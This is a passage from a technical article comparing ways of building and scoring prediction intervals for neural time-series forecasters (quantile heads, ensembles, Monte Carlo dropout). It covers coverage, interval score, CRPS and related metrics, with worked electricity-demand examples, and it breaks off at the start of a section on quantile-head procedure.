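# Prediction intervals for neural time-series forecasters: ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and quantile regression compared

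## What a prediction interval has to account for

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a region's hourly electricity demand. Forecasting means estimating its later values from what is known now. Many forecasters use neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. A training program tunes these weights until the outputs come close to known examples. Such a network usually returns one number for each future time step, with no estimate of how far off it may be. A grid operator also needs that estimate to decide how much reserve capacity to keep ready.

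A prediction interval is a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, for example "between 14,500 and 15,500 megawatts at 6 p.m. tomorrow, with probability 90%". Three common ways to get one from a neural network are to train the network to output quantiles, to train several networks and combine their forecasts, and to run one network many times with random parts of it switched off. These methods account for different causes of forecast error.

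### The forecasting set-up

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the forecasting problem as

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

where $t$ is the forecast origin (the last time step with known data), $h$ is the horizon (how many steps ahead the forecast reaches), $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the information available at the origin, $g$ is the network and $\theta$ stands for its weights. In practice $\mathcal{X}_t$ is an input window of fixed length. A demand forecaster might feed in the last 168 hours of demand, tomorrow's temperature forecast and the day of the week, and ask for the next 24 hours.

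Training examples come from sliding the window along the past data. For a one-step forecast from $p$ past values, each example is a run of $p+1$ consecutive values with the last as the target, so a series of $n$ values yields $n-p$ examples. A year of hourly data with a 168-hour window yields 8,592 examples. Neighbouring examples overlap almost completely, which matters a great deal for testing.

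The developer then splits the series into training, validation and test periods, in that order. The developer fits the weights on the training period, uses the validation period for choices such as when to stop training, and uses the test period only for measurement. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (Lebedev, Das and colleagues, 2025) forecasts hourly German electricity prices, training on October 2018 to November 2022, validating on the next twelve months and testing on the twelve after that. A full test year covers every season. Some evaluations also leave a gap between validation and test. For hourly electricity load, *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026) leaves 168 hours unused so that no validation target falls inside the test period.

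### Why a random split misleads

In other areas of machine learning, developers often set aside a random sample of examples for testing, which works when the examples are independent. Hourly demand isn't independent, because one hour's weather is much like the next's. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) points out that after a random split, the network has already trained on hours almost identical to those in the test set. It can then score well on 3 p.m. by interpolating between 2 p.m. and 4 p.m., but when it forecasts tomorrow, it has no later observations to interpolate from.

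Splitting data at random into training and test sets can make a model look more accurate than it will be on future data. In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict whether the next day would be wet in Bangladesh, given only the weather station and the date. They scored it by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Under a random split it scored 0.889, higher than any model in the study scored on future years. On future years the same kind of model scored 0.835, below the 0.859 from looking up how often it rains at that station at that time of year. The leak came mainly from neighbouring stations on the same day, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a single demand series. The choice of split can also change how models rank. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption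 Models* (2026), which used second-by-second records from a ship, the order of two model families reversed when the test data came after the training data.

Splitting a series in time order does not always keep information about the test data out of training. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, forecast daily temperature with an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. When they built the windows before splitting the series, some windows straddled the split. This made the error look up to 20.5% smaller in unshuffled ten-fold cross-validation, though typically less than 5% smaller in simple splits. Rescaling the data with an average taken over the whole series also leaks information about the test data into training.

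As an exception, Hewamalage and colleagues defend random cross-validation for models whose only inputs are the series' own past values, provided the model captures the series well enough that its errors are uncorrelated. Demand forecasts will often fail these conditions because they use weather inputs and their errors tend to persist. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, found lasting dependence in New England's hourly forecast errors even after correcting for the time of day and year.

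Data leakage can make a score over-optimistic, but its effect on prediction intervals is worse. If the interval width is based on errors on leaked data, the interval will be too narrow on new data, and a coverage check on the same leaked data will not reveal the problem.

### Coverage on average and coverage in each situation

The stated probability of an interval is its nominal coverage. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, count a method as valid if

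$$P(L \le Y \le U) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the two bounds, $Y$ is the outcome and $1-\alpha$ is the nominal coverage, so $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 90% interval. An interval spanning every possible value would pass, which is why width matters too.

The probability in that condition is an average over all inputs. Zhai and colleagues corrected published day-ahead demand forecasts for New England for calendar effects, then used one year's errors to set a single margin of 548.66 megawatts either side of the forecast. Over the following year, these nominal 90% intervals covered about 91.2% of the hours. But the intervals are equally wide at 3 a.m. and 6 p.m., even if the typical size of the errors differs between those hours. An interval that covers 99% of outcomes in twelve quiet hours and 81% in the other twelve also averages 90%, but an operator who relied on it in the busy hours would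 see 19% of outcomes fall outside it, nearly twice the stated 10%.

Conditional coverage is the stricter requirement that the probability hold for each input $x$:

$$P(L \le Y \le U \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Prediction intervals can reach their target coverage overall and still be unsuitable at particular times. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025), the baseline methods missed their target substantially in the early morning and the evening. Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, forecast flows on the power cables between Norway and Denmark. Its constant-width intervals covered the intended 80% of outcomes but at times included flows that were impossible given the available cable capacity. Intervals that varied with the inputs also covered 80%, with an average width of 151 megawatts instead of 175. Statnett notes that two horizontal lines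 can reach any desired coverage if they are moved until the right fraction of the data lies between them.

No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every input without assumptions about the distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from this limit. Roughly, an exact combination of temperature and past demand never recurs, so a forecaster can't check the coverage at that combination. A forecaster can, however, check coverage within groups, such as each hour of the day, weekends and very hot days. Very hot days deserve the most attention. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), which examines daily demand in the Australian state of Victoria, warns that satisfactory overall coverage does not imply coverage under extreme temperatures or high demand.

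Even average coverage is hard to estimate precisely, because forecast errors persist from hour to hour. If the errors in the New England data were independent, correct 90% intervals would have a 95% chance of covering between 89.1% and 90.9% of the hours in the test year, and coverage of 91.2% would suggest a fault. Zhai and colleagues allow for the persistence and estimate the range at 84.4% to 93.5%.

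### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Demand at 6 p.m. can differ between two working days even when the temperature, the weekday and the previous week's demand are the same, because households and factories do not behave identically each time. This randomness in the outcome, which remains even if the model is right, is called data uncertainty or aleatoric uncertainty.

Now suppose the evening is at 38°C and the training period contains only three evenings like it. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may agree closely on ordinary evenings but differ by hundreds of megawatts on this one, because three examples do little to constrain the forecast. This doubt about which model is right, given limited data, is called model uncertainty (or "epistemic" uncertainty). More hot evenings in the training data would normally reduce it.

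The boundary between data uncertainty and model uncertainty depends on the inputs. If the input window omits temperature, the effect of temperature on demand becomes part of the data uncertainty, and adding temperature to the window shrinks that part. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about measuring additional features, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division a modelling convention. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data of the same kind can never reduce some model uncertainty, although a single observation from a different source would remove it. In the demand example, ten more years of data under one fixed tariff would reveal little about how customers respond to a new one, while a short trial of the new tariff would reveal a lot. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*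 (2024) finds the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty contradictory and proposes to replace it.

A prediction interval has to cover the total uncertainty, however it is divided, so this dispute matters less for building one than it might seem. The distinction is still useful because a method can compute one part and leave out the other.

### The law of total variance

Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ predicts a mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$ for the outcome, and that the right weights are uncertain. Then

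$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma^2_\theta(x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mu_\theta(x)\big]$$

Total variance equals the average predicted variance, which represents data uncertainty, plus the variance of the predicted means, which represents model uncertainty. To see why, note that for fixed weights $\theta$ the average of $Y^2$ is $\sigma^2_\theta + \mu^2_\theta$. Averaging this over the weights and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the average of $\sigma^2_\theta$ plus the variance of $\mu_\theta$.

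Suppose five networks forecast 14,800, 14,900, 15,000, 15,100 and 15,200 megawatts for tomorrow at 6 p.m., and each predicts a standard deviation of 300. The data term, which is the average predicted variance, is 90,000, and the variance of the five means is 20,000. The total is 110,000, a standard deviation of about 332, so if the outcome is roughly normal, a 90% interval extends 546 megawatts either side of 15,000. An interval based only on the data term would extend 493 megawatts either side and cover about 86% of outcomes. One based only on the disagreement between the networks would extend 233 megawatts and cover about 52%.

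The law describes the networks' predictions, whether or not they are correct. If all five networks share a mistake, the second term stays small however large the mistake is. Many models simplify the first term. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) holds the predicted variance constant in its experiments, so the total can change with the input only through disagreement among the sampled models.

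### Three forms of distribution shift

Both terms come from the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data the model receives in use. Ordinary seasonal change need not count as shift if the training period contains whole years, but three other changes do.

A forecaster may receive inputs outside its training range, as when a heatwave reaches 42°C but the hottest training day reached 37°C, or when demand itself grows past its old maximum. Hewamalage and colleagues show a steadily rising series on which machine-learning models trained on raw past values have very little ability to forecast beyond the range of the training set. The usual remedy for such a series is to forecast the change from the last value instead of the level. More generally, the training data do not determine the function outside their range, so networks may disagree there and the model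 term may grow. However, the term need not grow, because networks of the same design can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

**The relation between input and outcome can change.** After thousands of households install solar panels, for example, demand from the grid on a sunny noon is lower than it used to be. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, and econometricians call a sudden case a structural break. The inputs still look ordinary, and both terms of the law depend only on the input and the old weights, so neither term grows. The interval keeps its usual width but is in the wrong place.

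When the **noise changes**, the average relation still holds but outcomes scatter more widely around it, while the predicted variance stays at its old level. The German prices that Lebedev and colleagues studied were unusually volatile from mid-2021 to December 2022, with large spikes. Negative prices also almost vanished in those months, and real episodes tend to mix forms of change in this way.

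### What each method measures in its basic form

A quantile head is an output layer that predicts chosen quantiles of the outcome, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which form the ends of a 90% interval. It captures only data uncertainty, because a single network produces one set of predictions, and model uncertainty is estimated from the differences between several sets.

A deep ensemble combines the forecasts of several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. If each network returns only a point forecast, an interval made from the spread of those forecasts, which Dewolf and colleagues describe as the naive construction, captures model uncertainty but leaves out data uncertainty.

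Monte Carlo dropout makes repeated forecasts with one network, switching off a different random set of its units each time. As with an ensemble, the spread of those forecasts estimates only model uncertainty. Adding a variance head, an extra output that predicts the variance of the outcome for each input, lets either method account for data uncertainty too.

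## Scoring intervals on coverage and width

Quantile heads, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout can all produce a lower and an upper bound for each future value, so a developer can score them the same way. The intervals should contain the outcome as often as stated and be narrow. These aims conflict because widening an interval raises its chance of containing the outcome.

### Coverage, coverage error and width

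Take a test period with $n$ outcomes $y_i$ and their intervals $[l_i, u_i]$. The empirical coverage $\hat{C}$ and the mean width $\bar{W}$ are

$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - l_i)$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Papers often label them PICP (prediction interval coverage probability) and MPIW (mean prediction interval width). The coverage error is $\hat{C} - (1-\alpha)$, the empirical minus the nominal coverage. A negative error means that the intervals miss more often than stated, which forecasters call under-coverage.

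A network that predicts a whole distribution gives intervals at every nominal level. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, therefore take the root mean square of the coverage errors at evenly spaced levels from 2.5% to 97.5%. Coverage at 90% can still be poor when this score is small, because one bad level among many has little effect on the average.

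Width is measured in the unit of the data, so an interval of 500 megawatts may be narrow for a country but too wide to be useful for a town. Dividing the mean width by the range $R$ of the outcomes gives the normalised width, or PINAW. But $R$ depends only on the highest and lowest outcomes, so a single spike can stretch it and make every interval in the period look narrower. Lebedev and colleagues report one such spike for November 2024, when the German electricity price exceeded 800 euros per megawatt-hour. Papers also take the range from different data. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses the test outcomes, while *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) uses the whole dataset. Normalised widths from different papers are therefore hard to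 compare.

Coverage and width are each easy to game when scored alone. Infinitely wide intervals cover 100% of outcomes, as Lawal and colleagues point out, and zero-width intervals have the best possible mean width. Requiring a coverage error of zero does not help much, because a forecaster can reach 90% coverage without any information about demand by issuing an infinite interval in nine hours out of ten and a single point in the tenth.

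### The coverage width-based criterion

Around 2010, Abbas Khosravi and co-authors proposed to combine the two measures in one number, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). Lower values are better:

$$\mathrm{CWC} = \frac{\bar{W}}{R}\Big(1 + \mathbb{1}\{\hat{C} < 1-\alpha\}\; e^{\eta\,(1-\alpha-\hat{C})}\Big)$$

If coverage reaches the nominal level, the criterion equals the normalised width. Below that level, an exponential penalty multiplies the width. The constant $\eta$, which Khosravi and co-authors set to 50, controls how steeply the penalty grows. For 90% intervals, the multiplier is 1 at a coverage of 90%, just over 2 immediately below it, 3.7 at 88% and 149 at 80%. A single extra miss can therefore double the result. Even a correctly calibrated method falls below 90% by chance in roughly half of all test periods, so this jump makes the criterion erratic.

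Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, raised a more basic objection, which is that the criterion is not proper. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution of the outcome. Writing $S(F, y)$ for the score of forecast $F$ when $y$ occurs, with lower values better, the condition is

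$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G$$

The score is strictly proper if equality holds only for $F = G$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in the standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the condition for scores where higher is better, so their formulas have the opposite sign. Under a proper score, forecasters can do no better than report what they believe. An improper score can reward them for reporting something else, so a comparison may rank methods by how well they exploit the score.

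Pinson and Tastu demonstrate the problem with independent outcomes between 0 and 1 that have density $12(x-\tfrac12)^2$, so most of them lie near the two ends. The true 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.017 and 0.983, so the perfect intervals cover 90% of outcomes with a width of 0.966, which gives a CWC of 0.966. A forecaster who randomly issues the full range from 0 to 1 with probability 0.9 and the single point 0.5 otherwise also achieves 90% coverage, but with a mean width of only 0.9, so these useless intervals get the better CWC. Because the formula multiplies by width, intervals of zero width have a CWC of zero, the lowest possible value, even if they miss every outcome.

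Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) responded in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”* by analyzing how the criterion had affected their intervals and discussing alternatives. The criterion remains in use. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the primary metric, and *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (2025) uses a related metric that also accounts for how far missed values fall outside the interval.

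Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared calibration measures on real, synthetic and deliberately miscalibrated data, and rated the CWC among the two most dependable. They mainly tested whether a measure ranks cases consistently with other measures. Consistent rankings don't rule out worse intervals getting a lower CWC, as they do in Pinson and Tastu's example. The risk is greatest when a developer tunes a network to minimise the CWC, because the tuning may produce such intervals without anyone intending it.

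### Pinball loss

A proper score for intervals can start from a score for a single quantile. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each megawatt the outcome is above the forecast and 0.05 for each megawatt it is below. Forecasting too low is therefore penalized 19 times as heavily per megawatt, so the best forecast is a level that outcomes seldom exceed.

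That level is exactly the quantile. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the outcome, so $F(q)$ is the probability of an outcome at or below $q$, and suppose for simplicity that $F$ is continuous. Raising $q$ by a small amount costs $1-\tau$ per unit whenever the outcome lies below $q$, and saves $\tau$ per unit whenever it lies above. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,\mathbb{E}\,\rho_\tau(Y,q) = (1-\tau)F(q) - \tau\,\big(1-F(q)\big) = F(q) - \tau$$

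The derivative of the expected pinball loss with respect to $q$ is negative when $F(q) < \tau$ and positive when $F(q) > \tau$, so the expected loss is smallest where $F(q) = \tau$. For the same reason, developers can train a quantile head on this loss.

Other losses also have their minimum at the quantile. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the score stays proper when $s(y)$ and $s(q)$ replace $y$ and $q$, for any non-decreasing function $s$, such as the logarithm for positive data. On a log scale, a 10% error adds about the same penalty for a town as for a country. Two proper scores can therefore rank the same imperfect forecasts differently.

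### The interval score

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, adds a penalty for misses to the width:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbb{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbb{1}\{y>u\}$$

At 90% nominal coverage, $2/\alpha$ is 20, so an outcome 30 megawatts above the upper bound adds 600 to the score. Developers average the score over the test period, and a lower average is better.

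The interval score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses at the two bounds, taking $l$ as a forecast of the $\alpha/2$ quantile and $u$ as a forecast of the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile. If $y$ lies inside the interval, the two losses are $\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)$ and $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-y)$. They add up to $\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)$, and multiplying by $2/\alpha$ leaves the width. If $y$ lies below $l$, they are

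$$\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)(l-y) + \frac{\alpha}{2}(u-y) = (l-y) + \frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)$$

and multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the width plus $\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)$. The case above $u$ is the mirror image.

Since the true quantile minimises each expected pinball loss, the true $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles minimise the expected interval score, which is therefore proper. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds 1 to the width in every hour and reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ in each hour when the outcome lies above the bound. These effects cancel on average when a fraction $\alpha/2$ of outcomes lies above the bound, which is 5% for a 90% interval.

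The 90% interval with the best expected score leaves 5% of outcomes on each side. When the data are skewed, this may not be the shortest interval that covers 90%. Solar output on a cloudy morning, for example, clusters near zero with a long tail upwards, so the shortest interval would start near zero and nearly all the outcomes it missed would be above it. Even a method that finds the shortest interval exactly can therefore score worse than one that leaves 5% on each side.

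In Pinson and Tastu's example, the interval score correctly ranks the perfect intervals as better than the all-or-nothing ones. The perfect intervals have an expected score of about 0.98. The all-or-nothing intervals have a mean width of 0.9, but their single points miss by 0.375 on average, and the penalty for those misses raises the expected score to 1.65.

Gneiting and Raftery give a more realistic case, where coverage and width are misleading even when a developer reports both. They simulated a series in which the next value is normal with mean $\frac12 x$ and standard deviation $|1+\frac12 x|$, where $x$ is the current value, so some steps are far noisier than others. They scored three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 forecasts each. The table shows the scores with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

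| 95% interval | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same two bounds at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest mean width at 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The intervals in the last row look best on coverage and width because they shrink to a single point when the noise is greatest. Collapsing the widest interval saves the most width and causes only one miss, which slightly wider intervals at quiet steps can offset with little added width. A demand forecaster built this way would give no usable interval on the most uncertain evenings of the year. The interval score penalizes misses by how far they fall outside the interval, so it ranks the true quantiles first.

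### A narrow forecaster can win while under-covering

Suppose three forecasters issue 90% intervals for the same ten hours. A's intervals are 20 units wide and miss twice, by 2 and by 4. B's are 40 units wide and never miss. C's are A's widened by 3 units on each side, so they miss only once, by 1.

| Forecaster | Width | Misses | Coverage | Penalty per hour | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
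| A | 20 | by 2 and by 4 | 80% | (40 + 80) / 10 = 12 | 32 |
| B | 40 | none | 100% | 0 | 40 |
| C | 26 | by 1 | 90% | 20 / 10 = 2 | 28 |

C has the best score, as it should. But A scores better than B, although A's intervals miss twice as often as stated and B's never miss. The score measures width and misses in the same units, and it penalizes B's 20 extra units of width in every hour more than A's two small misses. A may well be the worse choice for an operator who relies on 90% coverage to set reserves. A report that gives an interval score should therefore also give the coverage.

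The example also shows why C does better than A. Widening both bounds by one unit adds 2 to the score in every hour but cuts the penalty by 20 in each hour with a miss. With two misses in ten hours, the penalty falls by 4 on average, so widening lowers the average score by 2. With one miss in ten, the penalty falls by 2 on average and the score doesn't change, so widening A by 2, 3 or 4 on each side gives 28 in each case.

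The same thing happens in much larger samples. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar, with a typical error 1.55 times what their spread implied. Gneiting and Raftery built normal distributions around the mean of the five runs and multiplied every standard deviation by one factor $r$. The 90% intervals reached 90% coverage at $r = 2.11$, but their interval score was best at $r = 1.72$, where coverage was still below 90%.

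This is consistent with the score being proper, which guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. None of these forecasts was the true distribution. Some of the spreads were far too small relative to the others, and a single factor cannot correct that. Reaching 90% coverage means inflating every interval, including those that are already wide enough, and beyond a factor of 1.72 the extra width adds more to the score than the reduction in misses removes. Neural forecasters are imperfect in similar ways, so tuning their widths on the interval score may leave coverage below nominal.

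### Scores for whole distributions

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the pinball loss from two quantiles to all of them. For a predicted cumulative distribution function $F$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2 dz = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y, F^{-1}(\tau)\big)\,d\tau$$

where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the predicted quantile at level $\tau$. The score has the unit of the data, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value it reduces to the absolute error. A developer can therefore compare an interval method with an ordinary point forecaster on the same scale.

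For forecasts that come as a set of samples, as they do from an ensemble or from Monte Carlo dropout, another form is more convenient:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The five networks in the total-variance example forecast 14,800 to 15,200 megawatts in steps of 100. If the outcome is 15,300, their average distance from it is 300 and the average distance between two draws is 160, so the CRPS is 300 − 160/2 = 220 megawatts. Without the subtraction, the score would favour forecasts concentrated around one value, regardless of the real uncertainty.

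Some forecasters publish only a few intervals. For them, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes the weighted interval score. With a median $m$ and $K$ intervals at levels $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, the usual version is

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Big(\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}(l_k,u_k;y)\Big)$$

Each weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$ in the interval score, so every interval contributes the pinball losses at its two bounds, and the median contributes its own. The total is twice the average pinball loss over $2K+1$ quantiles, which approximates the CRPS. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. It usually covers eleven intervals, which *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) sets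 at nominal coverages from 10% to 98%. The score splits into a part due to width and parts due to misses on either side, so a developer can see whether a poor score comes from wide intervals or biased forecasts.

The negative log-likelihood works differently. It is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the observed value, and for a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

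$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The log-likelihood is strictly proper, and developers often train variance heads on it. But it requires a density, which a few predicted quantiles do not provide, and its values can't be read in megawatts. It also penalizes large misses much more heavily than the CRPS does. If an outcome moves from two to four predicted standard deviations from the mean, the CRPS rises from $1.45\sigma$ to $3.44\sigma$, while the squared term of the log-likelihood rises from 2 to 8.

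On the sea-level pressure data, the CRPS was best at an inflation factor of 1.62 and the log-likelihood at 2.41. Gneiting and Raftery trace the higher value to cases where the five runs almost coincided, so that an ordinary error amounted to many predicted standard deviations. Both scores are proper, and both correctly indicate that the original spread was too small. By contrast, the "probability score", the probability that the forecast assigned to values within one millibar of the outcome, was best at a factor of 0.02. This score is improper, although it sounds reasonable, and anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the forecasts needed almost no spread.

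A method's rank can depend on which score is used. Lebedev and colleagues found this for electricity prices, and Wibbeke and colleagues warn that when measures conflict, people can pick the one that makes a method look best. Developers can guard against this by naming the main score before they run the test.

### The sampling error of coverage

Empirical coverage is a proportion, so it varies from one test period to another even if the method is correct. If hits and misses are independent, its standard error is

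$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{C}) = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

The standard error of measured coverage is 2.0 percentage points for 90% intervals and 216 test values, the size of the synthetic test sets for which Schweizer and colleagues report scores. A correct method's coverage will fall between about 86% and 94% in 95 of 100 such test periods, so a two-point difference between methods may be chance. With only ten hours, the standard error is 9.5 points. A correct 90% forecaster would miss at least twice in ten hours about 26% of the time, so forecaster A's 80% coverage would prove little without a longer test.

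Schweizer and colleagues turn this into a minimum acceptable coverage

$$C_a = 1-\alpha-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

A correct method's coverage falls below the minimum, $C_a$, with a probability of about 5%. $C_a$ is 86.6% for 216 values and approaches 90% as the test period grows.

These formulas assume independence, and forecast errors usually persist. If demand runs above the upper bound at 5 p.m. because of an unexpected cold front, it will probably do so at 6 p.m. as well, and the second miss adds little new evidence about the method. Let $r_k$ be the correlation between hits $k$ hours apart. In a long test period the variance becomes approximately

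$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{C}) \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\Big(1+2\sum_{k\ge 1} r_k\Big)$$

If the correlation is 0.8 after one hour, 0.64 after two and so on, the bracket equals 9 and the standard error triples. The 216 hours then carry as much information about coverage as 24 independent hours, and the standard error is about 6 points. Zhai and colleagues estimated a range for New England about five times as wide as independence would imply, as if the year had one twenty-fifth as many hours. A developer can estimate the true sampling error by recomputing the coverage on many random selections of whole weeks from the test period, which keeps neighbouring hours together.

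### Coverage by horizon, series and subgroup

Average coverage can hide differences between horizons, just as it hides differences between hours of the day. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so intervals may over-cover the first steps of a 24-hour forecast and under-cover the last. Reporting coverage and width for each horizon shows this and requires no new forecasts.

Pooling over series hides similar failures. A model of 50 regions may over-cover in 40 of them and under-cover badly in the other ten. The largest regions also dominate an average interval score, because the score is in the units of the data. Scoring each series separately, or dividing its scores by a fixed scale for that series, avoids this. *EpiFlow* also computes coverage across locations for each date. Doing the same for electricity demand would identify days when demand falls outside the intervals in many regions at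 once, which is when neighbouring grids can least help one another.

For subgroups such as hours of the day or temperature bands, Lawal and colleagues report the lowest coverage of any group:

$$\hat{C}_{\min} = \min_{g}\ \hat{C}_g$$

where $\hat{C}_g$ is the empirical coverage within group $g$. In their tests on engineering data, under a moderate shift between training and test data, this was 5 to 10 points below the average coverage.

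However, the lowest of many coverage estimates is biased downwards. If a year of hourly results from a correct 90% method is split by hour of the day, each of the 24 groups has 365 values and a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Even with independent misses, the worst hour will typically show about 87% coverage. Lawal and colleagues allow groups with as few as 15 test points, where one miss changes coverage by almost 7 points. A low minimum is a reason to check that group in a second test period before blaming the method. Choosing a few large groups beforehand also helps.

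### The modified Winkler score

Schweizer and colleagues regard under-coverage as more harmful than excess width in many applications, and the plain interval score lets a forecaster like A win. They therefore propose a modified mean Winkler score (MMW) with an extra penalty for under-coverage. Write $\delta_i$ for the width of interval $i$ and $e_i$ for its miss penalty in the ordinary interval score, which is $2/\alpha$ times the distance of the miss. Then

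$$\mathrm{MMW} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_i + P\,e_i\big), \qquad P = \exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{\max(0,\;C_a-\hat{C})}{1-\hat{C}}\right)$$

with $\kappa = 2$. As long as coverage stays at or above the minimum $C_a$, the multiplier $P$ is 1 and the MMW equals the ordinary score. Below the minimum, every miss in the test period becomes more expensive. Unlike the CWC, the penalty starts without a jump and stays moderate. With 90% intervals $P$ can never exceed about 6.

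Forecaster A's score depends on the length of the test. Over ten hours $C_a$ is only 74%, so A's 80% coverage passes and its score remains 32. If the same pattern continues for 1,000 hours, $C_a$ rises to 88.4%, $P$ becomes 2.33 and A's score becomes 20 + 2.33 × 12 = 47.9. B now ranks ahead of A with 40, and C still leads with 28. Schweizer and colleagues want this order, and the penalty produces it only once the evidence for under-coverage is reasonably strong.

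The modification makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster knows the true distribution and issues its 5th and 95th percentiles. Those bounds minimise the expected interval score, so widening them by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises it only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. But coverage sometimes falls below $C_a$ by chance, and the MMW then adds a coverage penalty. Widening the intervals lowers the expected penalty in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, this reduction exceeds the increase in the interval score, so the intervals with the best expected MMW are wider than the true ones.

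This distortion is slight when misses are independent and the test period is long, because chance shortfalls in coverage are then small. Persistent errors make it larger. If the real standard error is three times what the formula for $C_a$ assumes, a correct method falls below the minimum in about 29% of test periods instead of 5%. The multiplier also depends on coverage pooled over the whole test period. A method that under-covers can therefore lower its multiplier by widening its intervals only in quiet hours, where a little extra width is enough to gain a hit, and leaving its intervals in the difficult hours unchanged.

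Schweizer and colleagues advise first discarding methods with unacceptable coverage, then choosing the one with the lowest MMW from the rest. After the discarding step, $P$ is 1 for every remaining method, so the ranking depends on the ordinary interval score.

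## Building intervals with a quantile head

At 90% nominal coverage, the interval score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Training a network on those two losses therefore minimises the interval score directly. A quantile head does this without assuming a shape for the outcome's distribution, and almost any forecasting network can have one.

### The procedure

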